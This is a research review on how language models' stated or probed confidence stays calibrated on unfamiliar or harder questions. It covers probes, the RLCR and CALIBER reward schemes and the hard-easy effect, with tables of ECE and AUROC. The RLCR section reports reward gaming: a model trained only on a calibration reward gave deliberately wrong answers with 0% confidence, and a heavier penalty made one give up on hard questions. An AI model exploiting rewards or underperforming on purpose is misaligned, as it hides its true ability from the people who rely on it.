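| 50% (training) | 80% | 20% | 0.80 | 0 |
| 80% | 94% | 50% | 0.80 | −19 points |
| 20% | 50% | 6% | 0.80 | +19 points |

The AUROC is the same in every row because the sign separates known from unknown questions equally well. But the right confidence also depends on the share of questions the model knows, and the estimator still uses the share from its training data. It is therefore underconfident on easier questions and overconfident on harder ones, much like the model that read typed and handwritten forms.

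The AUROC also falls if the estimator relies on a cue that stops working. For example, a famous name may indicate that a trivia question is easy, but this cue doesn't help rank arithmetic problems.

### Confidence stated in words

In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems to write a confidence, such as "61%", after its answer. The target confidence for each problem was GPT-3's accuracy on that type of problem, such as adding numbers of a certain length. Some targets were wrong for individual problems because a hard type can include easy cases.

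They tested the model on two other sets. "Multi-answer" problems have several correct answers, as in "Name any prime number below 208". These were much easier for GPT-3, whose median accuracy across problem types was 65%, compared with 21% on the training problems. "Multiply-divide" problems were slightly harder than the training problems.

The table compares stated confidence with three alternatives. The first is the best constant confidence for the training set. The second is the probability GPT-3 gives to its own answer, with no extra training. The third is the probability GPT-3 gives to "true" after being trained to label its answers true or false. The calibration error is the ECE with equal numbers of predictions in each bin.

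| Method | Multi-answer Brier score | Multi-answer calibration error | Multiply-divide Brier score | Multiply-divide calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.155 | 0.190 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.374 | 0.337 | 0.104 | 0.094 |
| Probability of "true" | 0.337 | 0.384 | 0.117 | 0.071 |
| Constant | 0.341 | 0.311 | 0.153 | 0.085 |

On the multi-answer problems, stated confidence had about half the calibration error of the constant. GPT-3 raised its confidence on the easier problems, but not enough, so it was underconfident. The other two methods were even more underconfident.

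On the multiply-divide problems, the constant was better calibrated than stated confidence. The constant's calibration error of 8.5 points is the difference in accuracy between the two sets, so that difference alone can't explain the 19-point error of stated confidence. GPT-3 must also have varied its confidence between problems in ways that did not match its accuracy. But the two Brier scores are almost equal, so stated confidence must have carried some information about which answers were right, which made up for its worse calibration.

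Lin and colleagues describe the result as moderate calibration under a substantial shift, which is fair for the multi-answer problems but generous for the others. They considered reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule more principled, but used ordinary supervised training because it was easier to run on OpenAI's service.

### Probes that read internal activations

Much recent work uses probes, small classifiers that predict from a language model's internal activations whether its answer is right. Training a probe, unlike P(IK) training, usually leaves the language model unchanged. *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 kinds of input for such probes on seven datasets of short-answer, yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions.

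The table shows how well three of the inputs separate correct from incorrect answers, measured by AUROC. The average activation is the mean over all the model's layers and the words of its answer. The attention ratio compares the model's attention to the question with its attention to the words it has already written. Internal variance combines differences between layers with the entropy of the model's word probabilities.

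| Input to the probe | Same dataset | New dataset, same format | New format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activation | 0.828 | 0.797 | 0.640 |
| Attention ratio | 0.824 | 0.821 | 0.547 |
| Internal variance | 0.756 | 0.760 | 0.746 |

(The first column averages five models and the others are for Qwen3 8B alone, so small differences mean little.)

The attention ratio was barely better than chance on a new format, but a developer who tested only on the same dataset, or on a new dataset in the same format, would have little reason to avoid it. Internal variance scored lower on the original dataset, but its score barely dropped with the new format. On a second model, Gemma 3 12B, raw activations and attention again lost much of their advantage, but the ranking of the individual inputs changed considerably, and no input was best in every test.

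A change of topic can also make predictions worse, even when the format stays the same. Srey and colleagues trained a probe on 256 factual claims from biographies written by Qwen3 8B. Its AUROC for distinguishing true claims from false ones was 0.78 on other claims from that set, but averaged 0.62 on eight other sets, which covered subjects such as films, cities and books. The entropy of the model's word probabilities, which needs no training, had an AUROC of 0.67 on the original biographies and averaged 0.68 on the other sets.

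### A probe trained in French

The difference between losing ranking and losing calibration is clearer when the language changes. In *Shared Doubt*, Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) trained a probe on Qwen3 8B's answers to French questions, then tested it in five other languages without retraining. The questions came from a translated version of the MMLU exam, with the answer options removed. AUROC again measures how well the probe's scores rank correct answers above incorrect ones.

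| Test language | Qwen's accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 27% | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| Spanish | 26% | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| Polish | 23% | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| English | 40% | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Japanese | 22% | 0.72 | 0.31 |
| Russian | 22% | 0.72 | 0.42 |

The AUROC fell by at most 0.06, while the ECE almost doubled in Japanese and rose by a factor of 2.6 in Russian. A probe trained on Russian answers had an AUROC of about 0.80 and an ECE of about 0.14, so the French probe lost some ranking ability and became much worse calibrated.

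This probe's errors in Russian were largely overconfidence, unlike those of the trivia-trained P(IK) estimator. Underconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the model's accuracy, which was 22%, so overconfidence accounted for at least 20 of the 42 points.

Kyriakou and colleagues found that ranking tends to get worse as languages become less similar, while calibration depends more on how much the model's accuracy differs between them. However, accuracy can't fully explain the calibration results, so the probe's confidence must have changed as well. Qwen was equally accurate in Russian and Japanese, but the ECE differed by 11 points, and a 5-point fall in accuracy from French is far too small to add 26 points to the ECE.

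Ranking sometimes gets worse when the language changes. On a second dataset, MKQA, the French probe had an AUROC of 0.64 in Japanese, compared with about 0.87 for a probe trained in Japanese. In Spanish, the French probe had the same AUROC as in French, 0.82, but its ECE rose from 0.12 to 0.20.

### From factual questions to mathematics, and from puzzles to software

*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) reports the largest calibration errors. Kale trained probes to predict whether the model would answer correctly, using activations recorded before it answered. An ordinary probe learned from right-or-wrong labels. A "distilled" probe learned to imitate another probe that could read the activations after the answer, when more information is available. The datasets covered factual recall, logic and mathematics. The table gives the average ECE for five open models,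 with 500 training examples.

| Tested on | Ordinary probe | Distilled probe |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| New dataset, same domain | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| New domain | 0.60 | 0.56 |

Kale balanced the datasets so that between 35% and 65% of answers were correct. A constant confidence of 50% would therefore have an ECE of at most 0.15. Both probes had a far higher ECE on a new domain. More training data did not help. The ordinary probe's ECE was 0.57 with 25 examples and 0.60 with 500. Distillation had no consistent advantage on new domains either.

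An ECE near 0.6 on balanced data suggests that the probes gave many questions a confidence close to 0% or 100% and were often wrong. Extrapolation could cause this, because a linear probe's score can become extreme when the activations are unlike those in its training data. Kale reports only ECE for these tests, so the probes might still have ranked some questions correctly.

Losses were more moderate in code generation. In a master's thesis, *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Klassert (2026) trained probes on algorithmic puzzles from LiveCodeBench and on practical tasks from BigCodeBench that use software libraries. For the model Qwen3-Coder, a probe trained on the puzzles distinguished correct from incorrect programs on the practical tasks with an AUROC of 0.65, compared with 0.68 for a probe trained on those tasks. On the puzzles, the probe trained on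 practical tasks had an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.90 for the probe trained on puzzles. In both cases, the transferred probe kept about 80% of the other probe's advantage over chance.

Across four models and both directions, AUROC changes ranged from a gain of 0.006 to a loss of 0.127. When Klassert instead left out all tasks that used one kind of library, such as cryptography, the average loss was about 0.02 or less for every model. Each transfer result comes from the best of six choices of activations, so a developer who had to choose in advance would probably do somewhat worse.

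These shifts are also smaller than Kale's, because both benchmarks consist of Python programming tasks and count a program as correct if it passes its tests. They are closer to the shifts in the tests by Srey and colleagues where the format stayed the same. The results are AUROCs, so they don't show whether the probes' confidence was still calibrated.

### A general sign of knowing, or features of the training questions?

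An estimator would transfer well if it relied on a pattern in the model's activations that accompanies correct answers on any task, but would fail to transfer if it had only learned which topics, wordings or answer formats happened to accompany correct answers in its training data.

Changes to the prompt provide some evidence that P(IK) reflects a general sign of knowing the answer, and not only which trivia topics are easy or hard. The 52-billion-parameter model gave a P(IK) of 18% to a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was founded in 2013. When the researchers put a Wikipedia article containing the answer before the question, P(IK) rose to 78%, although the estimator had never trained on questions with articles attached. On GSM8K, hints that led to the right answer raised P(IK) more than misleading hints did, and hints taken from other problems lowered it.

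GPT-3's stated confidence supports the same view. With 50 examples in the prompt, its calibration on the new problems was almost as good as after fine-tuning on 10,000. So few examples could hardly teach it from scratch which problems it gets wrong. It probably already had some internal information about this, and the examples showed it how to express that information.

But a general sign could reflect how hard a question is for any model, rather than what this model knows. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues trained estimators on two models, A and B, with the same design but different pre-training data. The estimators' scores reflected their own model's knowledge, but only slightly. A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on 650 trivia questions that only A got right and 0.408 on 826 that only B got right. B's averages on the same two sets were 0.409 and 0.477.

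They also trained each model to predict the other's success. B predicted A's results as well as A did, with an AUROC of 0.863 for both. A was slightly worse than B at predicting B's results, with an AUROC of 0.846 against 0.872. Much of what the estimators learned was therefore about the questions. What they learned can still transfer, since hard questions in a new subject may resemble hard questions in an old one, but it will fail if the model is unusually good or bad at the new subject.

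The failures on LAMBADA and on new answer formats are evidence that estimators also learn features of their training questions. Srey and colleagues' comparison of probe designs is further evidence. They found that probes with more layers improved some results on familiar data but generally did worse on new datasets, probably because they could fit more details of the training set.

The choice of training questions can make this worse. Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026), in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, point out that a strong model gets almost everything right on many available datasets. A probe trained on such data has few failures to learn from, so it may learn to give high confidence to everything. To address this, they damage a copy of the model, either by randomly switching off parts of it or by making it unlearn some easy questions. They train the probe on the copy's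 activations, then use it on the original model. This gave notably better calibration on hard questions than ordinary probe training, with little loss on easy ones.

On balance, the evidence supports a mixture of the two explanations. Estimators learn a sign that also works on other tasks, so their ranking is usually better than chance and sometimes almost as good as on familiar questions. But how much confidence they derive from that sign depends heavily on the training questions, and it can be too high or too low even when the ranking remains good. A developer who moves an estimator to a new task can therefore start with its ranking, but needs labelled answers from that task before treating its output as a probability.

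## Reasoning models rewarded for accurate confidence

Reasoning models are language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers usually train them by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each question several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Researchers have changed the score to also reward accurate confidence, so the model can learn to state its own confidence without a separate probe. "Out of distribution" again means unlike the questions used for this training.

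### Rewarding only correct answers

The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. An answer with probability $p$ of being correct has an expected reward of $p$, whatever confidence the model states. A model that claims 100% confidence every time earns as much as a perfectly calibrated one that gives the same answers. This reward also encourages guessing, because "I don't know" always earns 0 and a guess might earn 1. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument about benchmarks that score only accuracy.

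This reward neither favours overconfidence nor corrects a model that is already overconfident. In practice, overconfidence often gets worse. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes models becoming excessively confident in wrong answers. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that models with stronger training of this kind attempt far more factual questions instead of declining to answer.

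### The RLCR reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the squared confidence error from the usual reward. They call the method RLCR, for "reinforcement learning with calibration rewards". If $q$ is the stated confidence, and $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = y - (q-y)^2.$$

The table shows the reward for two levels of confidence, and its average for answers that are right 90% or 50% of the time.

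| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average if right 90% of the time | Average if right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.65 | 0.25 |

In both cases, the accurate confidence earns more. In general, the expected reward is

$$p - \bigl[(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)\bigr] = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

This gives the two parts of Damani and colleagues' theorem. For any answer, the best confidence is $q = p$. The expected reward is then $p^2$, so the best answer is the one most likely to be correct.

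The second part depends on the balance between the two terms. A model rewarded only for calibration can get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model this way, its ECE and its accuracy both fell to zero.

Doubling the weight on the squared error also causes trouble, because the expected reward for an honest attempt becomes $2p^2 - p$. This is negative when $p$ is below 0.5, so the model gets a higher expected reward by giving up on hard questions. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found this in practice in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model answered 9.6% of one dataset's hard questions correctly with this reward and 21.0% with the usual one. They also generalise the theorem to rewards whose bonus for a correct answer depends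 on the stated confidence.

The theorem identifies the confidence that maximizes the reward on a given question. But, as with any proper scoring rule, the reward depends only on the training questions, so the theorem doesn't guarantee accurate confidence on other kinds of question. It also doesn't guarantee that training will find the best confidence on familiar ones.

### From HotpotQA to six other datasets

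Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs. One of the two relevant paragraphs was missing in a third of the questions, and both were missing in another third, so the model had good reason to be uncertain.

They tested the model on 1,000 other HotpotQA questions, with both relevant paragraphs present, and on six unfamiliar datasets:

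- TriviaQA and SimpleQA contain factual questions, and those in SimpleQA are especially obscure.
- GSM8K and MATH-500 contain mathematics problems.
- CommonsenseQA tests everyday reasoning.
- GPQA contains difficult science questions written by experts.

They compared RLCR with the base model and with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only correct answers. They also tried two ways of getting better confidence estimates for the ordinary model's answers. One was a classifier, a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B trained to predict whether those answers were right. The other was a linear probe on the ordinary model's activations.

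| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | Average accuracy on the other six | HotpotQA ECE | Average ECE on the other six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 53.3% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 63.0% | 53.9% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary, with probe | 63.0% | 53.9% | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| Ordinary, with classifier | 63.0% | 53.9% | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 56.2% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

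RLCR had the lowest ECE on both HotpotQA and the other datasets, but its ECE rose sevenfold from HotpotQA to the others. Like the probe trained on French questions, it became less calibrated but still ranked answers about as well. Its AUROC for separating correct from incorrect answers was 0.69 on HotpotQA and averaged 0.68 elsewhere. In a repeat with another model, OLMo-2 7B, the ECE also rose, from 0.09 to 0.20 with RLCR and from 0.38 to 0.48 with ordinary reinforcement learning.

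The average combines overconfidence on some datasets with underconfidence on others. On SimpleQA, RLCR had an accuracy of 12.1% and an ECE of 0.34. On CommonsenseQA, it had an accuracy of 91.3% and an ECE of 0.30, which must be mostly underconfidence because overconfidence can contribute at most 0.087, the error rate. If all the error was in one direction on each dataset, mean confidence was about 46% on SimpleQA and 61% on CommonsenseQA. That would be a difference of 15 points in confidence, compared with 79 points in accuracy. On TriviaQA, where accuracy was close to that on HotpotQA, the ECE was only 0.06.

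The ordinary model had an ECE of 0.09 on CommonsenseQA, much lower than RLCR's. But its accuracy and ECE add up to about 1 on all seven datasets, which means it was almost completely confident on each of them. Its ECE was low on CommonsenseQA because it happened to be right 91% of the time there. Damani and colleagues call this match between confidence and accuracy spurious.

### Difficulty or unfamiliarity?

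In the table, only the base model had a lower ECE on the other six datasets than on HotpotQA. Its accuracy was about 14 points higher on those six, and accuracy plus ECE comes to about 93% in both cases, so its confidence probably stayed almost the same while the questions got easier.

The base model had no reinforcement learning on HotpotQA, so it is a useful control for difficulty. Damani and colleagues also ran an experiment with mathematics as the training subject. In that experiment, the same base model had an ECE of 0.39 on mathematics and 0.45 on the other datasets, where its accuracy was 8 points lower. In both experiments, its ECE was higher where its accuracy was lower.

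Difficulty also explains the result for ordinary reinforcement learning. The model's accuracy was 9 points lower on the other datasets than on HotpotQA, and its ECE was 9 points higher. But the training created this difference in difficulty. It made the model more confident on all the datasets, while raising accuracy by 23 points on HotpotQA and by less than one point elsewhere.

With RLCR, accuracy was only 6 points lower on the other datasets, while the ECE was 18 points higher. The model had learned a level of confidence that suited HotpotQA and did not adjust it enough for much harder or easier questions. When the new questions are about as hard as the old ones, calibration does not necessarily get worse. In a version with Qwen3-8B, accuracy was slightly higher on the six unfamiliar datasets than on HotpotQA, and every method had a lower ECE on them (0.17 compared with 0.23 for RLCR).

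Wang, Luo and colleagues (*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, 2026) ran a larger test, training Qwen3-8B on mathematics and evaluating it on eight mathematics datasets and eight others. The table gives average accuracy and ECE in percent.

| Method | Mathematics accuracy | Other accuracy | Mathematics ECE | Other ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 59.3 | 45.4 | 34.4 | 46.9 |
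| Rewarding only correct answers | 64.2 | 43.9 | 31.5 | 51.5 |
| RLCR | 65.3 | 44.0 | 14.5 | 31.2 |

Rewarding only correct answers slightly improved calibration on mathematics but made it worse elsewhere, so a developer who tested only on mathematics would have missed the harm.

The results for individual datasets help separate the effects of difficulty and unfamiliarity. On three mathematics datasets where the RLCR model was right 43% to 52% of the time, its ECE was about 23%. On two unfamiliar datasets where its accuracy was 48% and 55%, its ECE was 15% and 23%, so calibration was no worse on unfamiliar questions of similar difficulty. But on HotpotQA, also unfamiliar, its ECE was 19.8%, compared with 8.5% on a mathematics dataset with about the same accuracy. The highest ECEs, 48% and 56%, came from datasets where the model was right at most a quarter of the time. None of the mathematics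 datasets was that hard, so the results don't show how much of this miscalibration came from difficulty and how much from unfamiliarity.

### Why confidence responds so little

Even within mathematics, RLCR's confidence fell much less than its accuracy when the problems were harder. Wang and colleagues found that its accuracy was 39 points lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but its mean confidence was only about 10 points lower.

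They attribute this to how reinforcement learning explores, since a model learns only from the confidence values it tries. Before training, Qwen3-8B gave fewer than 5% of its answers a confidence below 50%. If the right confidence for a question is 30% but the model almost never outputs 30%, training has few chances to reward that value. After RLCR, the model still gave one of its three most common confidence values for about two thirds of its answers. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) also finds this clustering in RLCR and recommends calculating confidence from the model's output probabilities instead of having the model write a number.

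Wang and colleagues instead add a stage before reinforcement learning, in which they fine-tune the model on its own answers, with target confidences spread evenly between 0% and 100%. This lowered RLCR's ECE from 14.5% to 8.6% on mathematics and from 31.2% to 18.2% on unfamiliar questions, where it was still about twice as high as on mathematics. The added stage also lowered the average ECE of four other reinforcement learning methods on both groups of datasets.

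### CALIBER: confidence before and after reasoning

In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues at Cohere Labs (2026) ask the model for its confidence twice, before it starts reasoning and after it answers.

The two estimates have different targets. Before reasoning, the model has seen only the question, so the target is the percentage of its sampled answers that are correct. After answering, the model can also judge its own reasoning, so the target is 100% if that answer is correct and 0% if it is wrong. For example, if the model answers a question correctly in 24 of 32 attempts, the target before reasoning is 75% in every attempt, while the target after answering is 100% in the 24 correct attempts and 0% in the other eight.

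The reward adds a squared-error term for each estimate to the usual reward for a correct answer. When Finlay and colleagues trained everything together from the start, the confidence estimate made before reasoning soon took only a handful of values. So they first trained that estimate alone, for 400 of 500 steps in a 7-billion-parameter model and 100 of 500 steps in a 30-billion-parameter one.

They compared CALIBER with RLCR and with simplified versions of three other published methods:

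- COREA-lite asks for confidence after the answer, but its target is the share of sampled answers that are correct.
- CoCA-lite uses the same target but asks for confidence before reasoning.
- DCPO-lite asks after the answer and uses the midpoint between that share and the correctness of the particular answer. It is based on Ma and colleagues' method, but leaves out their separation of the training signals for answers and confidence.

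All the models were trained on mathematics problems with numerical answers. The table gives the ECE on new problems of the same kind and on three unfamiliar datasets. For CALIBER, the ECE is based on the confidence stated after the answer. "Swapped" is CALIBER with its two targets exchanged.

| Method | 7B: Mathematics | 7B: GPQA | 7B: TriviaQA | 7B: SimpleQA | 30B: Mathematics | 30B: GPQA | 30B: TriviaQA | 30B: SimpleQA |
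|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only correct answers rewarded | 0.211 | 0.609 | 0.317 | 0.789 | 0.162 | 0.400 | 0.418 | 0.942 |
| RLCR | 0.092 | 0.149 | 0.161 | 0.546 | 0.029 | 0.130 | 0.144 | 0.437 |
| COREA-lite | 0.079 | 0.218 | 0.121 | 0.464 | 0.039 | 0.090 | 0.183 | 0.492 |
| CoCA-lite | 0.070 | 0.387 | 0.130 | 0.661 | 0.023 | 0.190 | 0.183 | 0.756 |
| DCPO-lite | 0.059 | 0.127 | 0.141 | 0.540 | 0.027 | 0.100 | 0.119 | 0.374 |
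| CALIBER | 0.028 | 0.093 | 0.082 | 0.296 | 0.022 | 0.025 | 0.111 | 0.399 |
| Swapped | 0.024 | 0.123 | 0.128 | 0.529 | 0.087 | 0.143 | 0.256 | 0.536 |

Every method had a higher ECE on every unfamiliar dataset than on mathematics. The 30B model with CALIBER had the smallest rise, from 0.022 on mathematics to 0.025 on GPQA, even though its accuracy fell from 82% to 58%. Its confidence must have fallen by almost as much as its accuracy. However, this version of GPQA has only 198 questions, so the measured accuracy could easily be off by three points.

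The same model had an ECE of 0.399 on SimpleQA, where it was right only 5% of the time. Its mean confidence was about 45%, so the calibration error was almost entirely overconfidence. RLCR's confidence on SimpleQA was probably similar in the HotpotQA experiment.

The mathematics figures are slightly too favorable because Finlay and colleagues used the mathematics test questions to choose which saved version of each model to report. They did this for every method, so it should affect the size of the rises more than the comparison between methods.

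### Similar on mathematics, different elsewhere

On mathematics, the swapped version of the 7B model had a slightly lower ECE than CALIBER (0.024 compared with 0.028), a better Brier score and higher accuracy, so a developer who tested only on mathematics might well have chosen it. But its ECE on SimpleQA was 0.529, compared with 0.296 for CALIBER, and it was also worse on GPQA and TriviaQA.

The targets may not be the only cause of this difference. During the first 400 steps, Finlay and colleagues rewarded the swapped 7B model for correct answers as well as for confidence, while CALIBER learned only confidence. The swapped model therefore had five times as many steps with a reward for correct answers, and such rewards can increase confidence on unfamiliar questions. The swapped 30B model was already worse on mathematics, so it is weaker evidence that similar methods can diverge on unfamiliar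 data.

CoCA-lite had a misleadingly low ECE for a different reason. With the 30B model, its ECE on mathematics was 0.023, almost the same as CALIBER's, but its AUROC for correct against incorrect answers was only 0.51, compared with 0.80 for CALIBER. It probably gave nearly every problem a confidence close to its average accuracy of 83%. That kept ECE low on mathematics but not on SimpleQA, where accuracy was different and ECE was 0.756. A developer could have spotted this problem from AUROC on familiar questions. AUROC would have helped less with the swapped 7B model, whose 0.79 on mathematics was close to CALIBER's 0.81.

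### Explanations for better transfer

Damani and colleagues offer three possible reasons why RLCR stays better calibrated than the other methods on unfamiliar questions. One is that the model analyzes its uncertainty in writing before it states its confidence. When they told the trained model to skip this analysis, its average ECE on the six unfamiliar datasets rose from 0.21 to 0.26. Asking the ordinary model for such an analysis lowered its ECE from 0.46 to 0.39. The analysis therefore improves calibration, but less than the reward does.

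They also suggest that a model judging its own answers can reuse what it worked out while solving the problem, but another of their experiments makes it unlikely that this is enough by itself. They used reinforcement learning to train only the ordinary model's analysis and confidence, not its answers. The same model solved the problems and judged the answers, but its ECE on the unfamiliar datasets was 0.25, no better than the separate classifier's 0.24.

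Finally, Damani and colleagues suggest that confidence becomes more robust because it has to keep adapting as the model's accuracy improves during training. In the same experiment, training no longer aimed to improve the answers and calibration was worse than with RLCR, which is consistent with this suggestion. But the experiment also started from a different model, which they think may have been a poor starting point. They did not test the effect of changing accuracy separately.

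Finlay and colleagues suggest that CALIBER transfers well because the first estimate teaches the model to recognise from the question alone whether it is likely to succeed, but they leave testing this to future work. The results for their 7B model fit this explanation, as its mean confidence before reasoning was about 75% on mathematics and 38% on SimpleQA. The results for the 30B model do not, because its mean confidence before reasoning was between 88% and 94% on every dataset, for both right and wrong answers. It had hardly learned to recognise hard questions in advance and made almost all of its adjustment after reasoning and answering, so the explanation cannot account for its good calibration on GPQA.

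## Hard questions and the hard-easy effect

Researchers often test calibration on unfamiliar data that are also harder than the familiar data. RoBERTa's accuracy fell by 41 points from SWAG to HellaSWAG, and reasoning models were most overconfident on SimpleQA, where they were also least accurate. The rise in calibration error on unfamiliar data could therefore come partly or entirely from difficulty.

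The hard-easy effect is a tendency to be overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists first studied it in people, and Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff described it in 1977. It appears whenever confidence changes less than accuracy does.

### Regression to the mean

Suppose a model's accuracy and confidence both average 70% over many tests, but its confidence moves only half as far from 70% as its accuracy does.

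| Accuracy on the test | Mean confidence | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | −10 points |
| 70% | 70% | 0 |
| 50% | 60% | +10 points |
| 30% | 50% | +20 points |

In general, if confidence moves a fraction $k$ as far as accuracy around an average of $m$, then

$$\text{signed gap} = (1-k)(m - \text{accuracy}).$$

A researcher who used the 70% test as familiar data and the 30% test as OOD data would see the gap rise from 0 to 20 points, even if the model had trained equally on both kinds of question.

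Confidence can change too little between easy and hard questions because the model has imperfect information about difficulty. If its initial estimate of its chance of being right on each question contains random error, an estimate of 30% is probably too low, because questions near the 70% average are more common than very hard ones. The best estimate therefore lies between the initial estimate and the average. If the true chances and the errors both follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 20 points, the best estimate is exactly halfway, because the weight on the initial estimate is $k = 20^2/(20^2+20^2) = 0.5$.

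This model is calibrated over the whole mixture of questions, since half of its answers with 50% confidence are right. But on questions where its true chance of being right is 30%, its confidence averages 50%. It will therefore be overconfident on any test made up of such questions.

### Eleven language models on ordinary tests

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) looked for the hard-easy effect in eleven models, five of them reasoning models. The models stated a probability for each answer, and the researchers committed to their main analyses in advance. Across all tests, mean confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%.

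The table gives averages over the eleven models for four of the five ordinary tests.

| Test | Accuracy | Confidence | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | 96% | 91% | −5 points |
| SAT-EN (reading comprehension) | 94% | 82% | −12 points |
| BoolQ (true-or-false trivia) | 82% | 92% | +10 points |
| LSAT-AR (logic puzzles) | 59% | 84% | +25 points |

The fifth test, HaluEval, supplied answers for the models to judge. About half were deliberately wrong, and the models gave them an average confidence of 69%.

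The models were underconfident on the two easiest tests and most overconfident on the hardest. But difficulty doesn't explain everything, because the models were more confident on BoolQ than on SAT-EN, despite being less accurate on BoolQ. The tests also differ in format. On SAT-EN, for example, the models had to divide their probability among four options.

On the logic puzzles, seven models were right 29% to 45% of the time and were overconfident by 26 to 55 points. The other four were right at least 95% of the time, and ranged from 15 points underconfident to 4 points overconfident. All eleven answered the same puzzles, so the overconfidence depended on how hard the puzzles were for each model. There were only 86 puzzles, though, and the more accurate models may also be better at judging their own answers.

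### LifeEval: changing only the difficulty

Michael and colleagues created LifeEval to separate difficulty from subject and format. Each question gives an American's sex and current age. The model estimates the person's age at death and states the probability that its estimate is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers calculate the true probability from US government life tables. A question is easy when it allows a 20-year margin for an 80-year-old man, and very hard when it allows a one-year margin for a young adult.

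With a one-year margin, the models' mean confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. With a 20-year margin, their mean confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. Confidence therefore rose by 46 points, about 56% of the 82-point rise in the true probability. On a straight line through the two results, the signed gap is zero at an accuracy of about 66%. The 56% and 66% are close to the fraction of 50% and average of 70% in the invented example.

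The averages hide large differences between models. Michael and colleagues measured how much overconfidence rose for each one-point increase in difficulty. A value of 0 means that confidence falls as much as difficulty rises, and 1 means that confidence does not change. The five reasoning models averaged 0.17 and the other six 0.73. Claude Haiku 3 had a value of 0.996, so its confidence of about 80% hardly changed with difficulty. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest value, 0.05.

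Michael and colleagues attribute the effect to confidence being a noisy signal of accuracy, which makes it change less with difficulty than accuracy does. The hard-easy effect in people is often explained the same way. Michael and colleagues add that models may also be overconfident because they lack relevant information and nothing indicates that it is missing.

Claude Haiku 3's confidence did not respond to differences in the margin, and noise is not a convincing explanation. The question states the margin, so the model doesn't have to estimate it, and random errors in individual answers should mostly cancel out over nearly 200 questions with the same margin.

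LifeEval also differs from a hard exam because nobody can predict a stranger's age at death exactly. Even the best possible estimates would be right only 56.8% of the time on average, and most of the models came within four points of that. They misjudged the remaining uncertainty, whereas on an exam question a model may have no sign that its answer is wrong.

### The same facts with answer options

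*Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) made questions easier without changing the facts they tested. Six models answered 4,326 SimpleQA questions, first without help and then with four options, one of them correct.

| Model | Accuracy without options | ECE without options | Accuracy with options | ECE with options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 0.450 | 73.4% | 0.037 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 20.4% | 0.612 | 65.4% | 0.165 |
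| GPT-4o-mini | 8.5% | 0.750 | 47.4% | 0.320 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.8% | 0.810 | 44.0% | 0.361 |

GPT-4o seems to go from badly calibrated without options to very well calibrated with them, mainly because its accuracy with options happened to be close to its usual confidence. Accuracy plus ECE is between 77% and 86% for all six models, both with and without options. If the calibration error was all overconfidence, this sum equals mean confidence, which therefore stayed near 80% while the models' accuracy rose by about 40 points.

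The facts were equally familiar in both versions, so unfamiliarity can't explain the difference. But the format changed, and a well-calibrated model should have become more confident when choosing from only four options.

### Standard and hard tasks

The pattern also appears across a wider range of tasks. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 38 tasks in eight areas, including coding, mathematics and understanding people. The standard tasks came from BIG-Bench, an established public collection, and the hard ones came from benchmarks that challenge leading models. After each answer, the model rated its confidence from 1 to 10, which the researchers rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

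The signed gap was higher on the hard tasks for all twelve models, averaging +42 points compared with +20 on the standard tasks. It rose from −2.5 to +19.6 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and from +17 to +57 for the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 Instruct. The size of these gaps depends partly on the rescaling, because a rating of 7 out of 10 doesn't necessarily mean a 70% chance of being right.

Accuracy alone does not determine the gap. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B had similar accuracy on the hard tasks (28% and 27%), but their gaps were +20 and +49 points.

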